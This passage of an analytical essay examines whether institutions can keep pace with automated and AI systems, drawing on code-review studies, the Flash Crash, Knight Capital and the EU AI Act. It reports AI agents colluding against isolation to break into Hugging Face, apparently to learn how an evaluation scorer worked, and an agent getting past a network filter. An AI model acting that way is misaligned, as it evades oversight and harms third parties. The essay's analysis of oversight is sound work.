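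### Code that nobody has read

Software companies' records provide better evidence than psychology because they cover both the work and the checking. A programmer who wants to change a shared program submits a pull request, which colleagues can review before somebody merges it into the program.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) compares pull requests at one company before and after a "2x" mandate for higher output. The share with at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. AI-written changes were larger than the rest (a median of 66 lines versus 41) and took about 20% longer to merge after their first human review. According to the study, the company kept pace by letting work bypass human reviewers rather than by reviewing faster.

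People may have reviewed more pull requests in total even though the share they reviewed fell. If the number of pull requests doubled, then for every 100 at the start, the number with a human review would have risen from 89 to 136, and the number without one from 11 to 64. Human review would have grown by about half while output doubled, as the second premise describes.

The essential variable here is presumably software that works, and the study found no sign that it suffered. The rates at which the company merged changes and later reverted them stayed almost flat. But the study warns that the merge rate is a poor measure of quality once review is automatic or lenient. Reversions reveal only the faults that somebody noticed and chose to undo. The company therefore provides good evidence that the gap between output and human review is widening, but only weak evidence on whether the gap does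 any harm.

Reviews can also become less detailed while remaining as common. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) tracks pull requests from early 2024 to June 2026. Among those without traceable use of AI, the share with a human review stayed at about 80%, but by June 2026 the number of human comments per thousand lines had fallen to 46% of its early-2024 rate. For AI-assisted changes, it had fallen to 36%.

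A count of completed reviews alone would have shown no change. The drop in comments could mean that reviewers pay less attention, which would lower their effective variety, or that programmers submit cleaner code because AI tools catch small faults first. The group without traceable AI use probably includes some changes that AI helped write, so the comparison between the two groups is less reliable than it looks.

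Some software projects review changes least when they have the most reason to review them. *On Autopilot?* (2026), a study of open-source software, found that projects closed most AI-assisted pull requests without explicit review. About two thirds of these came from people who did not own the code they changed, and their changes went through faster and with less scrutiny than those of core members. When people worked without AI, the pattern was reversed. Habit or misplaced trust is a likelier cause than a shortage of reviewers, which could explain why a project checks less overall but not why it checks outsiders less than insiders.

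Other maintainers have stayed cautious. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) examines projects that use GitHub's automated Copilot Reviewer. At any given moment, an open bot-written pull request was 21.5% less likely to be merged if Copilot had reviewed it than if it had not, while a human-written one was 4.2% more likely. People or software in those projects still distinguish between the two, and the bots' changes wait longer as a result.

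### An attack that ended before anyone knew its source

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. On 20 July, a week after the attack ended, OpenAI found that its own agents had probably been responsible and moved to contain them.

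METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published its *Brief independent investigation* on 26 August. It reported that about 1,200 agents supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR judged that the main aim seemed to be learning how the evaluation's scorer worked.

The incident supports the first premise in two ways. A list of the ways each agent could misbehave on its own would have left out a joint attack by 700 of them. The attack was also over before anyone could begin a response that depended on knowing its source, although a company under attack can close off its systems without knowing who the attacker is.

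An organisation could have read all 70,000 messages if it had known they existed and assigned people to the job. At ten seconds each, they take about 194 hours to read, which is about 24 working days for one supervisor or three for eight people. The dates are equally consistent with a limit on human speed and with a company that was not watching the right place.

One incident also cannot show how often supervision fails. Researchers would need to know how many similar evaluations stayed within their bounds and how many break-in attempts people stopped.

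### Annual audits and monthly models

9to5Mac reported that Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026, and Reuters reported the launch of Claude Opus 5.5 three weeks later. An auditor who completed an annual review in August would not examine either model until the following year. If releases are spread evenly through the year, the next annual audit comes six months after a release on average, and the developer may have replaced the model by then.

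*From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (Janssen, 2026) argues from Ashby's law that a one-time audit, if it is the only oversight, is the wrong kind of instrument for a fleet of agents that choose their own paths. Janssen calls this an application of the law and "not an information-theoretic proof". Telukunta and colleagues repeat the argument in nearly the same words but leave out the caveat.

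Whether annual audits are too rare depends heavily on whether they are the only oversight. An annual visit is frequent enough to check things that change slowly, such as whether a developer has trained staff and an emergency procedure. As with yearly restaurant inspections, an analyst should ask what happens between audits before concluding that they are too rare.

More frequent checks may not help if the records lack the information needed to detect a violation. In Janssen's example, one agent in an organisation is allowed to read confidential documents about a deal, and another is allowed to send messages to a trading desk. The rules are broken only if information from the documents reaches the traders. A log that lists each action and its time cannot show whether this happened, however fast somebody reads it and however many entries it has. The log would also have to record which data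 are confidential and where the content of each message came from.

Janssen predicts that adding more logs of the same kind will bring less and less benefit. The planned test would give the same cases to three panels of experts, each with a different type of record, but Janssen has not yet reported results. If the prediction is right, an institution can fall short in what it observes as well as in how fast it observes it, and comparing its speed with the machines' speed would miss the first problem.

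Lawmaking is even slower. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the European Union's AI Act is based on the assumption that a system's risks stay fairly stable after release, and that the Act's intermittent monitoring is poorly suited to agents. The Act also divides enforcement between national authorities and a central AI Office, which could delay intervention, and it requires technical expertise that governments struggle to provide.

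The Act was proposed in April 2021 and entered into force in August 2024. In June 2026 the EU postponed its duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. Those duties include human oversight, which Telukunta and colleagues still describe as enforceable from August 2026. The first of these duties will now apply more than six years after the Act was proposed. The postponement was a political choice, and officials could not have prevented it by processing information faster.

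### Capacity, authority and will

John Flach, an American psychologist who studies how people control complex systems, objects that organisations pool the variety of their members. Comparing a fleet of agents with one supervisor therefore leaves out most of the regulator. The eight people who read the 70,000 messages are a simple example. A company can combine an engineer who recognises a fault, a lawyer who knows the rules and a manager who can stop the work, none of whom could do the job alone.

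Pooling works only if information reaches somebody who can act on it. In July 2026, Hugging Face knew about the attack and OpenAI had control of the agents, but at least four days passed between Hugging Face's disclosure and OpenAI's discovery. Both companies had people who could respond, but information was slow to pass between them.

Pooling also adds little if everyone makes the same mistakes, as when the dairy, the shop and the café all buy the same test kits. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* cites an estimate that three companies supplied 88% of the language-model services that businesses bought through programming interfaces in late 2025. Institutions that adopt AI to keep up may therefore share blind spots, reducing the variety of society as a whole even as each institution becomes faster.

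Other failures have little to do with capacity. In May 2026, Starbucks in South Korea launched a "Tank Day" tumbler promotion on the anniversary of the 1980 Gwangju massacre. Many people thought its slogan, which a generative AI tool had reportedly produced, mocked the country's democracy movement. Seven people had approved the campaign in four stages. Some reportedly signed without opening the attachments, and somebody added the slogan later without sending it for approval. Any of the seven could have checked the promotion's name and date, and adding another approver who did not open the file would not have helped.

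Researchers can separate these causes by dividing a delay into its parts. Suppose a regulator takes 100 days to halt a harmful automated service: two to notice the problem, eight to investigate it and 90 to obtain a court order. Software that makes the investigation ten times as fast would cut the total to about 93 days, while a law letting the regulator issue a temporary order on its own authority would cut it to ten. Even ten days may be too long if the harm doubles every week, and the investigation would then be the main source of delay.

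## How a shortfall in variety can be closed, and at what cost

A regulator that cannot keep up with an automated service may still be able to switch it off. This weakens the premise that institutions cannot make up a shortfall in variety. They can also prevent disturbances at the source, extend their responses with tools or other people, or decide in advance what they want so that fewer decisions reach them. Fast automated systems were operating in financial markets long before anyone supervised AI agents, and regulators have documented two of the failures there in detail.

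### One halt for many disturbances

In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and largely recovered in well under an hour. Staff of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) investigated. According to their *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings* (2010), a large investor started an automated program at 2:32 p.m. to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, futures that track the S&P 500 share index. The program was set to a target of 9% of recent trading volume, regardless of price. Fast trading firms bought the contracts and resold them to one another, which raised the volume, so the program sold faster.

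The price of the E-Mini fell more than 5% in the four and a half minutes before 2:45:28. Mother Jones (2010) quotes the investigators' finding that the program had by then sold about 35,000 contracts, worth $1.9 billion. Researchers have since disputed how much of the crash the program caused.

At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in the E-Mini for five seconds. According to the trade association FIA, the exchange designed the safeguard to interrupt a cascade of stop-loss orders, which sell automatically when a price falls to a set level and so push it down further. Traders could enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, and CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, credits this with starting the recovery. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* notes that prices rose even though the selling program kept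 running until 2:51.

The exchange did not need to know who was selling or why, because the same pause would have been a reasonable response to a faulty program, a typing error or a false rumour. Under the covering-set definition of requisite variety, a regulator needs far fewer responses when one of them works against so many disturbances.

The timing of the recovery is strong evidence that the pause caused it, but one case is not proof, since the sellers might have been about to stop anyway. The recovery was incomplete. FIA reports that the gap between buying and selling prices soon returned to normal, while the number of orders waiting in the market stayed much lower than before. The pause covered only futures, and at about the same time buyers disappeared from the market for many individual shares, some of which sold for a penny.

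An advisory committee to the two regulators concluded that the five-second pause had worked well but could be too short after major news, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*. Five seconds is a long time for a trading program, but people need longer to check whether a report of a bank failure is true.

After the crash, regulators required every US exchange to stop trading a share for five minutes if its price moved by 10% within five minutes (CNNMoney, *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'*, 2010). From 2013 the exchanges replaced this rule with moving price bands. They now reject trades outside a band around the share's recent average price, and halt trading only if the price stays at the edge of the band. The newer rule stops less trading, because trades within the band can continue.

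### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

The halt for individual shares was in force on 1 August 2012, when a software fault at the broker Knight Capital caused losses of more than $460 million. Knight accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how a technician installed new code on seven of the eight servers that sent the firm's orders to exchanges but missed the eighth, which still held a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 Knight had moved the counter this function used to check whether an order was complete, and had not tested the function since.

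When the market opened, the eighth server kept placing trades for customer orders that Knight had already filled. It turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes.

The halt rule was poorly suited to this fault because it protected prices, while the variable that went out of bounds was Knight's own exposure. The rule did not apply in the first fifteen minutes of trading, and it reacted only to large, fast price moves. The SEC counts 37 stocks in which the price moved by more than 10% while Knight did over half of the trading, and some of those moves may have taken longer than five minutes. A halt in one stock would also not have stopped the server from trading the other 153.

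One of Knight's own limits capped the price of each order, but it did not cover orders that arrived before the market opened, as these 212 had. The firm had also set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares piled up, but exceeding it did not stop any orders. The unwanted positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, so an automatic cut-off at that limit could have acted within the first second or so. Instead, the firm relied on people watching a screen that gave no alerts, did not show the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy.

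Knight's staff could have disconnected the server, but they had no procedure specifying when to do so. They tried to repair the fault while the system was still trading, and removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. The old function then started on those servers too. Disconnecting the server, though crude, would have been much better than attempting a precise repair.

### What a halt gives up

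Suppose that suspending an automated service costs $1 million in lost business, and a serious fault left running costs $50 million. If suspension prevents the whole loss, the operator should suspend the service as soon as the chance of a fault exceeds 2%. If more customers come to depend on the service, so that a suspension costs $10 million while a fault still costs $50 million, the operator should wait until the chance exceeds 20%, and faults will run longer while the evidence builds up. Suspension therefore becomes harder to use as people rely more on the system, unless they keep a fallback such as staff who can do the work by hand.

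Gardhouse and colleagues raise two further difficulties with AI agents. Someone has to specify in advance which events should trigger an emergency stop, and an agent in a new situation may cause harm in a way that nobody specified. Restoring a system also requires a safe earlier state to return to, which may not exist after an irreversible action. Knight, for example, could disconnect its server but still had to close billions of dollars' worth of unwanted positions.

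The problem with triggers is less serious for limits on totals. A cap on money spent, messages sent or data copied can stop a fault that nobody foresaw, if the fault uses a lot of what the cap measures. It would not stop an agent from sending one confidential document to the wrong person.

### Fewer disturbances at the source

Regulators can also require firms to attenuate disturbances themselves. In November 2010 the SEC adopted a rule requiring brokers to have controls that block erroneous orders and orders beyond preset financial limits. The SEC therefore doesn't need a separate response to every possible software fault, but it does need to know whether the brokers' controls work.

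Knight had been subject to this rule for more than a year before its collapse. Its compliance department had listed the firm's existing controls, confirmed that they functioned, and concluded that the firm met the rule. Nobody considered what would happen if the order system malfunctioned. In October 2011 Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million when one desk used test data in live trading, and it had responded by changing that desk's system and checklist. The firm later paid $12 million in what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement of the rule. How well a legal duty to attenuate works depends on how well the firm anticipates what could go wrong.

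Liability avoids some of this problem. If owners must pay for the damage their systems do, they have a reason to look for precautions that no regulator has thought of. But Knight's loss was 38 times its later penalty, and the risk of such a loss had not led it to have a second technician check the installation. Liability is weaker still when the possible harm exceeds what the owner could pay.

Rate limits give people time to respond. Suppose an agent can make 1,000 payments a minute of up to $100 each, and its owner needs 30 minutes to notice a fault and stop it. The agent could lose $3 million. A cap of ten payments a minute would reduce that to $30,000. But if the business needs 500 payments a minute, the cap would make most customers wait.

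Restricting permissions removes some disturbances altogether. If a company lets some agents read confidential documents and others send messages to traders, and keeps the two groups unconnected, it does not have to detect leaks between them. However, it loses the work that needs both permissions, or must pay people to do it. Licensing lets a regulator examine a developer before the public is exposed to harm, but the cost of a licence may keep small competitors out. If most institutions then depend on a few suppliers, there are fewer independent faults, but each does more damage.

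### Slower development

Slowing AI development would reduce the growth rate of disturbances. An institution whose capacity grows by half each year falls behind if disturbances double every year. If slower development stretched the doubling time to two years, disturbances would grow by about 41% a year, and the institution's capacity would grow faster than they did.

A single pause does much less. It delays the schedule by the length of the pause, which helps if somebody uses the time to finish a particular job, such as installing a missing safeguard. AI companies tried such pauses in 2026. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026) that OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic disclosed in *Improving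 our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused some riskier training for several weeks.

On 20 September an agent in an OpenAI training run got past a network filter and queried an outside chatbot. *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, September 2026) reported that OpenAI stopped the run and announced a wider pause for its most capable models. This shows that a company can stop its own work at short notice. The breach came about three weeks after the large training run had resumed from an earlier pause, so that pause had not closed every gap, though more breaches might have occurred without it.

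Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued for a more lasting slowdown in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026). He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, the one step it could take alone. A company that slows down by itself may lose customers to competitors, and the public then faces nearly as many disturbances as before. Anthropic had already dropped its pledge to pause whenever its safeguards were inadequate. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, February 2026) reported that the company would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors.

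Others oppose a general slowdown. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, implied that one was unnecessary, though he also said Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety concerns (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, September 2026). The Associated Press reported the same month that President Trump had vowed never to "stifle" AI.

Delaying new models would also delay any better medicines or cheaper services they might lead to. It could hold back institutions too, since a regulator may need the next generation of AI tools to supervise the present one. A slowdown therefore helps narrow the gap if an institution's capacity grows mostly through hiring, training and new laws, but it holds back both the institution and the systems it regulates if that capacity grows mostly through new models.

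### Amplifying the regulator

Ashby ended *An Introduction to Cybernetics* with the question of how a small regulator could control a large system. He argued that nobody can magnify regulation directly, any more than they can magnify energy, but that a regulator can draw on variety from elsewhere. One way is to work in stages. A homeowner chooses a thermostat once, and the thermostat then adjusts the heating thousands of times.

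The same method could work for a fleet of agents that takes a million actions a day, a thousand of them harmful. Suppose a supervisor chooses one of 1,024 possible settings for an automatic filter, a choice that carries 10 bits. If the setting is right, the filter's decisions then carry about 11,400 bits a day. This is consistent with the law of requisite variety, because the filter gets its information from the agents' actions and not from the supervisor. The hard part for the supervisor is finding out which setting is right.

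Institutions can amplify their capacity with other organisations as well as machines. Hadfield and Clark (2023), in *Regulatory Markets*, propose that governments license private companies to regulate AI. Hadfield then worked at the University of Toronto and OpenAI, and Clark at Anthropic. They argue that governments lack the technical knowledge to write detailed rules, while industry bodies that have the knowledge do not answer to voters. In their scheme:

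- The government sets the outcome it wants, such as a maximum rate of fraudulent transactions.
- Private regulators apply for licences and must show that their methods achieve that outcome.
- Companies that use AI must buy the services of a licensed regulator, and the regulators compete for their business.

A private regulator of banks might, for example, require automatic access to samples of each bank's transactions and audit them with machine learning. It could also work in many countries and adjust its service to each government's targets. Hadfield and Clark expect competition to produce supervisory technology that the public sector is unlikely to build.

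If five licensed private regulators supervise 2,000 companies, the government has to watch five regulators instead of 2,000 companies. But a company that can choose its regulator has a reason to prefer a lenient one. The government must therefore measure outcomes itself, or at least check the regulators' figures, and be willing to withdraw a licence. Measuring outcomes is feasible for fraudulent payments, which customers usually notice and report. It is much harder for rare disasters, because even a careless regulator may go ten years without one. Hadfield and Clark accept that regulatory markets will not suit every circumstance.

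Federated supervision divides the work among public authorities that share rules and findings. If twenty authorities each examine a different set of 50 systems, they cover 1,000 in total, and a fault that one authority finds can lead to action by all twenty. They would cover far fewer if they all examined the same popular products, and they would lose time if they had to settle which of them should handle a case. Gardhouse and colleagues expect such disputes over AI agents, because an agent's work can cross the boundaries between authorities.

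### Keeping the amplifier to its purpose

An automated supervisor that pursues the wrong goal quickly repeats its mistake. Between 2013 and 2019, Dutch authorities used automated systems to flag welfare applicants as likely fraudsters, and wrongly accused thousands of families. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* suggests that the software in effect looked for features related to nationality and income rather than fraud itself. The systems amplified the authorities' capacity to accuse people, but not their capacity to check whether the accusations were true.

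When harm is rare, random checks are a weak way to test a filter that makes more decisions than an institution's staff could read. If one action in a thousand is harmful, a random sample of 300 contains no harmful action 74% of the time, even if the filter does nothing. A better test is to give the filter 300 actions that the staff know to be harmful. If it stops all 300, the staff can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1% of such actions. With a thousand harmful actions a day, up to ten might still get through. This assumes that the test cases resemble the real ones and that the filter does not treat them differently because they are tests.

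When one AI system oversees another, the two may share a weakness, especially if they come from the same developer. An institution can reduce this risk by using different kinds of checks, such as a second model, a fixed spending limit and a human review of complaints. It still needs somebody who can recognise a failure without help from the system that failed.

Telukunta and colleagues propose tying an agent's freedom to its record. They adapt the error budget, a practice from software engineering in which a team sets how much failure it will accept over a period. A company might allow its agents ten wrong refunds a month. If they reached that limit by the 12th of the month, a person would have to approve every refund until the month ended. This would be more gradual than stopping the agents completely, but the company would have to discover wrong refunds quickly, and customers seldom complain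 about refunds they should not have received.

Amplification can also replace the abilities it was meant to extend. Klarna's AI assistant handled two thirds of its customer service chats in 2024, before the company admitted that it had cut its staff too far. The share of chats an assistant handles can overstate the work it saves. Suppose the remaining third are unusual problems that each take three times as long as a routine one. The assistant then removes only 40% of the work, and a company that cut its staff by two thirds would have little more than half the people it needed.

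*Reframing AI Loss of Control* cites a similar loss of skill in medicine, where doctors who had regularly used AI during bowel examinations became worse at detecting growths. A regulator's inspectors could likewise forget how to do the software's work and be unable to take over when it fails. Regular practice without the software would reduce this danger, but would also give up part of the saving that justified using it.

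Amplification can raise a regulator's capacity without closing the shortfall, because the companies it regulates can use the same tools. If a tax office uses AI to examine returns faster, companies may use AI to file more complicated ones, and the office will need more AI to keep up.

### Settling the goals in advance

People would not have to keep pace with an automated system if they could tell it what they wanted and then leave it alone. In the simplest case, the owner of a thermostat sets it to 20 degrees once and doesn't have to adjust it when the weather changes.

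Suppose an AI system always reports honestly and recognises when it is unsure what its supervisors want. It takes a million actions a day and asks about one in 10,000, so people get 100 questions a day. If it grows to a billion actions a day and asks about the same share, they get 100,000. To keep the number at 100, the share must fall to one in ten million, so the system must become surer of what people want as fast as it grows. That might happen if it repeats familiar tasks on a larger scale, but it is unlikely if growth brings new kinds of task.

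People could also run out of questions to answer. If each answer settles a whole type of case, and there are 36,500 types, people who answer 100 questions a day finish in a year. This assumes that no new types appear, that the system applies each answer as intended, and that people do not change their minds. If new types keep appearing, the work never ends. For example, if the number of types grows with the square root of the number of cases, a million cases might contain 1,000 types and 100 million might contain 10,000. Each new case is then less likely to be of a new type, but if the number of cases doubles every year, the number of types still grows by about 41% a year.

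How much people must explain to a system depends on how far it already shares their concepts. A person needs only a few words to ask a colleague to keep the kitchen clean, because both know roughly what "clean" means. A system with very different concepts might need an enormously detailed account of human preferences, perhaps almost as detailed as a description of a human brain. It would then have to keep consulting people, or simulations of them, on important decisions, and the problem of speed would return.

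Even a system that doesn't deceive its operators can follow a short instruction too literally. In the Flash Crash, an investor's selling program followed its instruction to sell 75,000 contracts in proportion to trading volume, and finished in about 20 minutes. The CFTC and SEC found that the same investor had once taken more than five hours to make a sale of that size, using some manual trading and programs that also took account of price and time. The later instruction left out price and time, which matter far more in a falling market than in a calm one.

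Public institutions have a further problem because their goals are supposed to change. Voters may elect a government with different priorities, or courts may rule an old policy unlawful. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* warns that an organisation may keep an expensive AI system on its original goals because replacing it would cost too much. Settling goals in advance therefore works as a way to reduce later decisions only as long as someone can still change those goals.

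### What European law requires of human oversight

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. After the postponement in June 2026, it will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems for listed purposes such as education and the administration of justice, and from 2 August 2028 to those in regulated products. Many AI agents will fall outside it because the Act does not classify them as high-risk. The article does not require a person to approve every decision. Several of its requirements correspond to the means described above.

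| What an overseer must be able to do | Related means | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| stop the system in a safe state | coarse response | whether a safe state exists, and when to stop |
| disregard, override or reverse an output | coarse response | whether there is time before the output takes effect |
| notice anomalies and interpret outputs | amplification by tools | how many cases one person can follow |

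Other parts of the Act attenuate disturbances by banning some uses of AI and requiring checks before a high-risk system goes on sale. The Act also classifies many systems by their intended purpose, so it relies partly on goals settled in advance. That works for software that marks exams, but each user may give a general agent a new purpose.

Gardhouse and colleagues find a gap between how oversight is designed and how it is used. The developer must build in the means of oversight or specify them for the organisation that will use the system. That organisation must assign competent people who have the authority to act, and it must monitor the system and suspend it if certain risks appear. In their reading, however, the Act does not clearly require the organisation to carry out the developer's more complex oversight measures. The developer may also receive too little information about the underlying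 AI model to explain the system's behaviour.

An authority could test oversight by planting a harmless fault in a company's agents and measuring how long the overseers took to notice and stop it. It could then compare that time with how long a real fault would take to do serious damage. Telukunta and colleagues recommend introducing faults deliberately to check safeguards. At Knight, such a drill could have revealed before August 2012 that the staff did not know when to disconnect a server.
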